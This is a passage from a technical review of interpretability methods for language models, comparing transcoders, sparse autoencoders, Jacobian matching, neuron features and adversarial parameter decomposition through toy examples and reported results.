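- Adding up the lengths of a latent's write directions separately, so that writing to four layers counts as 4 instead of 2. They considered this the most promising change.
- Letting each latent write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. This would prevent long jumps and make training cheaper, but a latent could still skip steps within its range.
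- Penalising large differences in activity between layers. This might force a CLT to invent latents for layers that do little.
- Rewarding latents whose activity follows that of the original neurons in each layer.

Another commenter had tried separate lengths while training CLTs for Qwen 3, an open language model. This barely changed how unevenly the active latents were spread over the layers, and it made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The tanh may partly explain the small effect. In the example above, the single latent's penalty would rise from tanh(2) to tanh(4), which is still only about 1, compared with 3.05 for four separate latents.

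Combining layers has also caused difficulties for crosscoders, a related method that learns one set of latents from several layers at once. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that the latents' write directions are spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drive each latent. Many of these latents detect surface patterns such as digits. A latent that appears to span many layers may therefore not represent anything the network maintains across them.

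### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A third commenter wanted to see inputs on which the hand-built network and its CLT give different outputs, and suggested using values other than 1 and −1. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network has e = 2 and i = 1, although c and d match. Nothing in the CLT's 16 training inputs would have trained it to reproduce this response. A difference in outputs would show that the two mechanisms differ. The researchers liked the idea but replied that even matching outputs on new inputs would not prove that two mechanisms are the same, since there are several ways to multiply any two numbers correctly.

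Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), before transcoders were in common use. They trained small transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A transformer's second attention layer found the matching bracket by comparing queries with keys. They simplified the queries and keys by keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most on training strings.

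The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were almost always correct. The simplified vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lose finer details that the original needed for less familiar strings.

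A feature can matter to a network's answers and still account for little of the variation in its activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network trained to report an easy feature and a hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when only the two directions with the most variation were kept, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

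Studying a simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate how well the original performs. In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its single best match. The simplified model agreed with the original on both familiar and new patterns, but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time in models trained on Java code and measured how often the model's predictions stayed the same. How much this agreement fell on unfamiliar code depended on the task. For one head that behaved like an induction head, agreement on repeated words was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on programming languages the model had not seen. They found no extra loss of agreement on Java code with deeper nesting than in training. Testing on new data reveals a substitute's errors only if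 the predictions on that data depend on what the substitute got wrong.

These simplifications are cruder than transcoders, all the models were small, and the tests changed only one component at a time. The results still show that a simplification can closely match the original on training data but fail on even modestly different data. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with no error on its training data might also make large errors on new text. They hope that training on varied text and matching every layer's output will reduce this risk.

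### Do sparse autoencoders work on new data?

An SAE can also rely on patterns that hold only in its training data, although it does not replace a layer's computation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic vectors with known features. During training, feature 1 might occur with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never 1 with 3. The researchers then tested the SAEs on the missing combination.

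The SAEs failed to recover the features reliably. The task was solvable, since a search given the true directions supported about 97% accuracy on a classification task with new combinations, even with 10,000 features. The researchers then replaced an SAE's encoder with the same search, using the directions the SAE had learned. Recovery hardly improved, so the learned directions were the main cause of the failure. More training data did not close the gap.

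Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not repeat this test on language models, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. Their experiments on Pythia and Gemma used familiar kinds of text, so they don't show how often SAEs fail this way in practice.

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B to unfamiliar text: newer web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to cause false answers. They argue that a network's activations vary mostly in certain directions, which change with the type of text, while an SAE's or transcoder's write directions stay fixed.

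The proposed remedy leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same latents fire at the same strengths, and refits the write directions to about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text. For a GPT-2 transcoder on the prompts designed to cause false answers, this reduced the change in loss from 0.047 to 0.001. The effect of removing the 32 most important latents, on a normalised scale, rose from 0.74 to 0.96. But rotating the write directions into the space used by the new activations lowered that score to 0.44, so the mismatch in directions can't be the only problem.

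GPT-2's weights are the same whether it processes a web page or a financial filing. If the refit shows that a latent needs a different output direction for each, its original direction probably wasn't a fixed part of GPT-2's mechanism. Lim and colleagues concede that a latent's meaning and causal effects may change even when it fires on the same inputs.

Other results are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. Several of the latents that worked best on the original data also worked well on new questions about equations, but only a few did on two other new datasets. The usual way of selecting latents could miss good ones, so a failure on new data may come from the choice of latent rather than the SAE. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that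 classifiers using SAE latents did better on unfamiliar images than those using the original activations.

How researchers measure success also matters. A latent that never fires on unfamiliar images makes no false detections on them, but *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that it may also miss many familiar examples of its concept.

Reconstruction error can give some warning before an SAE is used on new data. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which steers image classifiers with SAE latents, proposes turning the steering off when the SAE leaves too much of the variance unexplained. On one dataset, though, steering improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points even with 44% of the variance unexplained. Checking reconstruction error needs no labels, but it detects only substitutes that have become inaccurate. It would not flag the CLT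 of the XOR network, which has zero error on all 16 inputs.

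## Does matching a layer's derivatives show that the mechanism matches?

A replacement layer can give the right output on every text in a sample and still respond wrongly when its input changes. Researchers can test this response on the same sample by comparing the replacement's derivatives with the original layer's. Each derivative measures how much one output value changes relative to a very small change in one input value. A layer's Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives at a given input.

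### The Jacobian of a small layer

Take an MLP layer with two inputs and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The outputs are y₁ = a + b and y₂ = 2b. On the input (3, 1), a is 4 and b is 2, so the output is (6, 4). If x₂ rises by 0.1, a rises by 0.1 and b falls by 0.1. The two changes cancel in y₁, while y₂ falls by 0.2. The derivatives with respect to x₂ are therefore 0 and −2.

Each active neuron adds a table to the Jacobian. This table is the outer product of the neuron's output and input weights, which multiplies every output weight by every input weight. Neuron b has output weights (1, 2) and input weights (1, −1), so its table has rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). A neuron that is switched off adds nothing, because a tiny change in the input leaves it at zero.

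Now suppose a transcoder has one active latent here, with strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) and write direction (3, 2). Its strength on (3, 1) is 2, so it also outputs (6, 4). But its Jacobian is quite different:

| Part | y₁ per x₁ | y₁ per x₂ | y₂ per x₁ | y₂ per x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron b | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Whole layer (a + b) | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Transcoder latent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

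When x₂ rises by 0.1, the layer's second output falls to 3.8 and the transcoder's rises to 4.2. The usual score for such a comparison is Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between the two tables when each is treated as a list of numbers. In this example, the alignment is 0.34.

Olah argues that the Jacobian comes close to capturing a single layer's mechanism. The weights are a poor standard because different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and threshold while halving its output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. It also preserves the outer product of the neuron's input and output weights, which is what the neuron adds to the Jacobian when active. Comparing Jacobians over many inputs also shows which neurons are active together.

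A match at one input proves much less. Suppose another transcoder has two latents, ReLU(2x₁) writing only to y₁ and ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) writing only to y₂. Its output and Jacobian match the layer's at (3, 1) and at every other input where a and b are both active, yet none of its latents corresponds to neuron a. At (1, 3), where b is off, the layer gives (4, 0) and this transcoder gives (2, 0). Only a sample that includes such inputs would reveal the difference.

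### Training a transcoder to match

Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. For the one-latent transcoder above, it is 1 + 9 + 0 + 16 = 26.

A real layer with 2,560 inputs and outputs has about 6.6 million derivatives at each token position, so calculating them all would take a lot of compute. Olah instead estimates the penalty by picking a random vector v and measuring ‖(J_MLP − J_transcoder)v‖², which compares how the two layers respond to a small step in the direction v. In our example, v = (1, 1) gives 32 and v = (1, −1) gives 20, and their average is the correct value of 26.

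Training on derivatives is older than transcoders. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) cites Czarnecki and colleagues, who used it for neural networks in 2017 under the name Sobolev training.

A Jacobian-matching penalty removed the memorising latent in Olah's absolute-value example, but the ordinary latents for the memorised input's three nonzero coordinates remained slightly rotated. The July 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution.

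One difficulty is that a transcoder can match a derivative at one input but not at nearby inputs. Suppose we add the latent ReLU(4x₂ − 3.99), with write direction (0, −1), to the one-latent transcoder. On (3, 1) its strength is only 0.01, so it hardly changes the output and adds almost nothing to a penalty on total strength. But it lowers the derivative of y₂ with respect to x₂ by 4, from 2 to the correct −2. If x₂ falls to 0.99, the latent switches off and the derivative is wrong again.

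Olah observed latents of this sort, with large weights and thresholds so high that they were barely active. A tanh penalty on strength helped, because it comes closer to counting active latents. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which takes little compute to estimate from the lengths of its read and write directions.

Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable. Suppose a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other features. When that feature alone is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for it and nine small ones for the other features those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce those nine side effects.

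### How close can a sparse replacement get?

A transcoder with too few active latents could not match all of the layer's derivatives. Each active latent adds one outer product to the transcoder's Jacobian, so the Jacobian's rank (the number of independent directions in which the output can respond) cannot exceed the number of active latents. In the small example, the best possible single latent would reach an alignment of only 0.93.

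In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues try to avoid this limit by replacing the MLP with a set of matrices, only a few of which are active on any input. Each active matrix transforms the whole input vector and can have a rank of up to 512, whereas a transcoder latent adds only one direction. In an 18-layer language model, these replacements had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders at the same L0. Larger transcoders also seemed to have worse alignment than smaller ones.

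The researchers call these results preliminary and note that the higher rank partly explains the gain. A better match is useful for predicting how the layer responds to small changes, but it doesn't show that the layer divides its work into the same matrices. The researchers also found many of the matrices hard to interpret.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use derivatives for a different purpose in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and the original MLP still does the computation between them. A penalty pushes most derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents towards zero, so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents. With 32 latents active on each side, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 derivatives can be nonzero at one position, which keeps the compute needed for training manageable.

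The resulting connections were sparser in trained Pythia models than in copies with random weights, so this measure reflects something the models learned. Sparse connections are easier to read, but the decomposition is trained to produce them, so they are not independent evidence that the model itself uses those latents.

### Neurons as an alternative

The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's Jacobian, so neurons are an obvious alternative to learned latents. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders because an interpretable feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and circuits built from neurons become unmanageably large.

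Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They reused the subject–verb agreement task on which Marks and colleagues had found that circuits needed far fewer latents than neurons. They point out that earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the true neurons in the middle of the MLP. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the SAE circuits.

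Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups. Changing any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name other states' capitals. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

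Neurons also score only slightly below SAEs and transcoders on benchmarks. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. On sparse probing, neurons scored 0.83, while an SAE and a transcoder each scored 0.85. On auto-interpretation, neurons scored 0.71 and the transcoder 0.79, but the neurons' score rose to 0.77 when only the ten most active neurons at each position were counted.

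Most of the transcoder's latents did not match individual neurons. For 66% of them, no neuron's write direction reached a cosine similarity of 0.3. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split the neurons into simpler parts or invented features the MLP doesn't have. Their experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used Jacobians to examine this question in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They studied models with gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to one direction when its value is positive and to another when its value is negative, so they count each neuron as two units. They call a transcoder latent a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of one unit, usually with cosine similarities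 above 0.6 or 0.7.

Neuron features are a minority of latents but are active much more often than the rest. About two thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary and accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations. They were generally less common in early layers. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so these features are not exact copies of neurons.

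At the same layer, the Jacobian of a whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone gave about the same alignment, while the other latents alone gave about 0.05. The alignment for the whole transcoder ranged from 0.20 to 0.30, depending on the transcoder. In most other layers, the alignment for the other latents was slightly higher, at around 0.1, but the neuron features still accounted for nearly all the alignment.

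The MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, but this doesn't automatically favour neuron features in the test, because a latent that correctly described several neurons working together should also match part of that sum. If Olah is right, a feature spread over ten neurons should produce the largest component. Superposition can therefore explain why the alignment is well below 1, but it doesn't easily explain why the other latents add so little. A better defence of those latents is that cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest derivatives, so a latent could correctly describe a small part of the layer's computation and barely affect the score.

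### Seeds and starting weights

Many SAE latents do not reappear when training starts from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski next tested whether transcoder latents do, by training pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22. They counted a latent as shared if the other transcoder had one with similar read and write directions. With about 262,000 latents, 20,400 were shared, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. By these figures, about 89% of neuron features reappeared, compared with about 3% of other latents. Increasing the dictionary to a million latents raised the shared count only to 22,000.

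The result does not hold for every design. A JumpReLU transcoder of the same width had 67,000 shared latents but only 13,000 neuron features, so most of its stable latents did not match any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these latents. Their abstract states that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. That claim is too strong unless the unmatched latents are artefacts that training produces every time.

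They also compared the latents' trained directions with their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder, the median cosine similarity between trained and starting read directions was about zero for neuron features and 0.48 for the other latents. Many of the other latents had therefore moved surprisingly little, which fits the idea that their directions are partly arbitrary. However, in the one JumpReLU transcoder they could check, most active latents had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

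In one comparison, 11% of latents had a read direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's. Initializing the read directions at neurons raised that share to 92%. But in transcoders with 32 active latents, the same change raised Jacobian alignment only from 0.225 to 0.238. A read direction that resembles a neuron's is evidently not enough to reproduce what the neuron does.

### Which replacement is better?

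If neuron features provide most of a transcoder's faithfulness, we might do as well as the transcoder by keeping the MLP's most active neurons and dropping the rest. Without correction, this worked badly in Gemma 3 4B. The KL divergence was high, and the squared error was larger than if we had always guessed the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output of each layer. The corrected neurons had lower KL divergence than transcoders but explained less of the variance. The same pattern held in other models.

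The small layer at the start shows that a replacement can match a layer's derivatives well and still reconstruct its output poorly. If we keep only neuron b on the input (3, 1), the Jacobian alignment is 0.91, far above the transcoder latent's 0.34. But the output is (2, 4) instead of (6, 4), while the transcoder latent reproduces the output exactly. In the later layers of the Gemma models, pruned neurons without any correction also had Jacobian alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than that of transcoders.

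Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. The KL result supports this less than it appears to, because they trained the linear maps partly to reduce KL but did not give the transcoders this extra training. The advantage in Jacobian alignment does not have this problem.

Other results in the same paper favour transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they chose the single unit that best predicted it and checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder latents and for none of the chosen neurons. Classifiers that used several neurons could detect the pairs very accurately, so the neurons carried the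 information, but no single neuron isolated it. The transcoders' advantage depended on how they were trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% with an ordinary TopK one.

Another example is a prompt that asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red". Three of the neurons active at layer 22 are polysemantic. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "red". A TopK transcoder has latents that seem to fire only on "red". The write direction of one latent has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a combination of four neurons' directions, compared with 0.73 for the nearest neuron alone.

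These latents describe the input more clearly than any single neuron does. It is less certain that the model itself has a variable for "red" or "social security", and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave that open. In the sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, the neurons were the true parts by design, but in an ordinary model, a mismatch with single neurons doesn't show that a latent is wrong.

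### From tiny changes to large ones

A Jacobian describes a layer's response only to changes too small to switch any neuron on or off. Ablating a latent or swapping its value between texts is a much larger change. Shabalin and Piotrowski state that they measured faithfulness only through first derivatives, not under interventions. They also limited the Jacobian analysis to JumpReLU transcoders, although their clearest results on seeds and starting weights come from TopK transcoders. Most of the models they examined were dense, meaning they use the whole MLP at every position, whereas most leading open models now use a mixture of experts.

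Lange and colleagues also have only preliminary results for cross-layer transcoders. In two of these transcoders, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They argue that such latents skip steps, which would explain this pattern, but a latent that correctly represents a persistent feature might not resemble any one neuron either.

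One of their case studies does include a larger intervention. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing them lowered accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a transcoder that write to the same part of the output, and removing them all lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 whose write directions were close to a neuron's lowered it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24, which they treat as artefacts of incomplete training, had no noticeable effect.

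The figures don't fit that explanation very well. With the 63 neuron-like latents already removed, ablating the other 24 caused a further drop of 45 percentage points. Those 24 latents may carry information that the model needs only when the rest of the mechanism is damaged. Examining their derivatives or ablating only those 24 would not reveal this.

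## Does surviving every combination of ablations show faithfulness?

In that addition experiment, the damage from removing the 24 latents depended on what else was missing. Parameter decomposition tests for this kind of dependence. If a network doesn't need certain parts for a given input, removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, shouldn't change the output.

The parts are the rank-one pieces of the network's weight matrices, and ablating a part means subtracting it from its matrix. The result is still a network with the original layers and nonlinearities. A part can read and write only where its matrix does, so it can't skip a layer the way the latents of the XOR network's cross-layer transcoder did. The researcher also doesn't have to choose a replacement value for an activation.

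### Three methods, four demands

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each part of the decomposition influenced the output, kept the most influential parts, and trained them to reproduce the original output without the others. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. But each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of compute, and the results were sensitive to the training settings.

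*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposed a cheaper successor, SPD, which uses rank-one parts and tests them with random partial ablations. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, also searches for the ablations that do the most damage. They make four demands of a decomposition:

- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- As few parts as possible are necessary on any one input.
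- Any set of parts that includes the necessary ones gives the right output, whatever else it includes.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Training turns these requirements into penalties. One penalises the size of the remainder, which is whatever the parts leave out of each weight matrix. Another penalises the number of parts in use. Two more measure the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and ablated networks, one under random ablations and the other under adversarial ones.

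The last penalty encourages simplicity. A rank-one part can still do two unrelated jobs on different texts, so VPD favours splitting parts that are used often. The penalty is roughly s × log₂(1 + s) for a part necessary at s positions. One part necessary at 50 positions has a penalty of about 284, while two parts each necessary at 25 positions have a combined penalty of about 235.

### Two parts that cancel

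The third demand is much stricter than a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once. Suppose that on some input, part A adds 3 to a value inside the network and part B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unimportant in that test. But removing only A lowers the value by 3, and removing only B raises it by 3, so both count as important under the third demand.

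This matters because a decomposition can contain made-up parts that cancel out. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, a blog post that explains SPD, describes one such decomposition. If a matrix leaves a vector of two numbers unchanged, a faithful decomposition has one part for each number, and needs both parts when neither number is zero.

Now suppose the inputs point in only four directions, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The fake decomposition has one part for each direction. Each part reads and writes only its own direction, so each input needs just one part. The four parts add up to twice the original matrix, but "filler" parts that are never necessary can subtract the excess. The table shows what happens on the input (1, 0), for which the correct output is also (1, 0).

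| Parts switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| The 0° part only | (1, 0) |
| All parts | (1, 0) |
| The 0° part and the fillers | (0, 0) |
| The 0° and 45° parts | (1.5, 0.5) |
| All four direction parts, without the fillers | (2, 0) |

The fake decomposition passes if we compare only the first two rows, and it would beat the genuine one because it uses fewer parts. Comparing the other rows shows that it is fake.

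Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme version, in which every text in the dataset has its own part that produces the right output for that text alone. One more part makes all the parts sum to the network's weights. Someone could build this lookup table without looking inside the network, and it would be useless on new text. It would still pass a test that removed all the unnecessary parts together.

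### How VPD chooses the ablations

A second neural network looks at the original network's activations and gives every part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each position. A part with an importance of 1 has to stay, and one with an importance of 0 should be removable. VPD then multiplies each part by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.7, so the part keeps 70% of its strength.

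SPD draws each r at random. If parts A and B both have an importance of 0, their combined effect is 3 × (m_A − m_B), which has an average size of 1 under random masks. An adversary would set one mask to 1 and the other to 0, for an effect of size 3. The gap grows with the number of parts. If 100 such pairs affect the same value, random masks typically cause an error of about 12 because most of the effects cancel, but an adversary can cause an error of 300.

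VPD's adversary repeatedly adjusts the values of r in whatever direction increases the KL divergence. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without adversarial training, an adversary could make the outputs worse than random ones.

Varying the masks also limits what the importance network can contribute. In the fake decomposition, choosing the right part amounts to doing all of the matrix's computation. The importance network used for VPD is large enough to make this a real concern. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model it was used on, and it can also read text after the current position. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training on the importance values alone would easily give almost perfect outputs, but would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

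### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices in a four-layer language model. These matrices contain 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 parts, and about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these were necessary at each position.

The table shows the loss and the pretraining compute recovered under different masks. Pretraining compute recovered is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss. All rows but the first leave out the remainder.

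| Parts switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each part at its importance value | 2.99 | 9% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Randomly masking the supposedly unnecessary parts does less damage than removing them all, probably because random masks leave them at half strength on average. Together, these parts therefore still do something useful.

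Adversarial masks do far more damage, and the damage grows as the adversary searches longer. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A uniform guess among the model's 50,277 tokens would have a KL divergence from the original predictions of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8. Removing only "unnecessary" parts can therefore leave the model's predictions further from the original than a uniform guess would be, so the decomposition, taken literally, fails its own third requirement.

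Adversarial masks are still useful for finding parts that a simpler test misses. The model predicts a closing `>` after `< u , v`. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found a set of 14. Ablating two of these together in the original model lowered the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.046, so those two clearly matter. But the set of 14 failed completely under adversarial masks. When they used adversarial masks to search for the parts behind a similar prediction after `< u`, they found 162.

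### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers at once, using either VPD or transcoders. At first VPD clearly did better, raising the loss less than both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with similar sparsity, under each of three ways of counting active parts. But this comparison favoured VPD because they had trained it to preserve the model's output, while they had trained the transcoders to reconstruct each layer's activations.

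When transcoders were also trained on the model's output, VPD's clear lead disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. However, these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained on activations from the intact model raised the loss by about 3 when given activations that earlier transcoders had altered, and those trained on altered activations did badly on intact ones. VPD's results barely changed between the two conditions.

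Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating each MLP. This is convincing, because an accurate copy of an MLP should work on either kind of input. VPD's stability is weaker evidence for the method, because its training includes many partial ablations that resemble these conditions.

### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition should not survive every adversary. Suppose a network in superposition has 10,000 circuits that are inactive on the current text, but each adds 0.001 or −0.001 to the same value. These contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. An adversary that removes only the negative ones can raise the total to about 5 and change the output. If we insisted on complete robustness, we would have to call all 10,000 circuits important, and the explanation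 would be too long to use.

The arithmetic is the same as for parts A and B, so we need some way to tell noise from a genuine fault. One difference is that noise changes from text to text, so a mask that does damage through noise on one text will usually fail on the next. If A and B oppose each other on every text where they are active, removing A does damage on all of them. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks across a batch of 128 texts.

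They also suggest, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should survive the ablations people are likely to make. For example, someone might remove the parts a model uses for biology and want its other abilities to stay the same. That choice of parts is unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text. If it does, the damage should be limited to a few inputs.

This is a good argument against demanding complete robustness, but it does not excuse the results above. The adversary that produced the KL divergence of 25 already had to use the same masks across the batch, which was meant to make it rely on systematic faults. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible. They also note that the test may be too strict in another way, because it ablates rank-one parts separately even when several belong to one larger mechanism.

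Robustness matters most for combining explanations. Suppose one text needs parts A and C and another needs B and C. A, B and C together explain both texts only if including B doesn't disrupt the explanation of the first text and including A doesn't disrupt that of the second. An explanation of a whole subject might combine thousands of parts, most of which are unnecessary at any one position. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

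Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, came close to testing this directly. (Sharkey also helped develop VPD.) They decomposed only the mechanisms that the same four-layer model uses on CSS, the language that styles web pages, and left the rest of each matrix in one piece. This gave 1,638 parts, of which about 90 were necessary at any one position. With only these 1,638 parts switched on, the model had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. Together, the parts therefore kept much, but not all, of the model's behaviour on CSS.

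### Editing the weights by hand

If the parts are real, they should also be useful for changing a model. Bushnaq and colleagues found several parts that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. When they replaced the write direction of one of these parts with the direction that promotes the letter "o", the model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, `:o`.

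Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with a standard method that trains a small correction to the same matrix. A correction trained on 10 examples changed nearby text less than the hand edit did but had more side effects elsewhere. With 947 examples, the trained correction was better on both measures. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and say they chose an easy case.

The edit supports the claim that this part recognises emoticons. It gives little evidence about what the part normally writes, because the edit overwrote that direction.

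Vigouroux and Sharkey ran an experiment that also used the write directions. In Python code, "import numpy as" usually continues with "np", and "import pandas as" with "pd". In a 12-layer model, they found parts specific to each phrase and swapped the write directions within two pairs of these parts. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. They tried only these two pairs. Training had never rewarded the parts for working after such a swap, so the result is better evidence of faithfulness than another ablation would be. But Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised phrases are relatively easy targets.

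### False explanations that would still pass

Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all four demands "strong candidates" for a network's true mechanisms. Meeting all four would still leave some doubt, because networks often have several mechanisms that do the same job. Suppose a network uses both A and B, and either part alone can produce the right output. The output changes only if we remove both. A decomposition could give A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. Every permitted mask would then keep A, so no adversary could change the output by altering B. This answer also better meets the demand for few parts, although it omits half of what the network does.

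Redundancy is the reverse of the cancelling case. Trying more combinations of ablations doesn't help, because the masks never remove a part with an importance of 1. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that decompositions may lose mechanisms this way and say the problem is still unsolved.

The test also can't determine how to split a computation whose parts are always needed together. For example, we could split the 2×2 identity matrix, which outputs its two input numbers unchanged, into one part for each number or into parts for the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the same matrix, and if every input needs both parts, both pairs pass the test. Grouping the two parts into one mechanism solves this case, but the individual directions within it have no meaning.

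A commenter on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post announcing VPD, worried that the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens, whereas VPD looks for parts that are rarely necessary. One of VPD's developers replied that it can find very common parts. In one attention layer, it found two parts that help the model attend to recent tokens, each necessary at more than 96% of positions. The developer conceded that it would be hard for VPD to separate several circuits in the same layer if every position used all of them.

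Different VPD training runs produce different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part to the most similar part from a run with a different random seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained to reconstruct activations. Transcoders trained on the model's output scored slightly lower than VPD, at 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

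The number of parts VPD used was much more stable. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above) when VPD had between half and four times as many parts available as in the main run. Transcoders used more latents whenever they had more available. VPD's stable count is good evidence that it does not keep splitting parts to fill the available space, but it doesn't show that VPD finds the same parts each time.

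### Must the parts add up to the weights?

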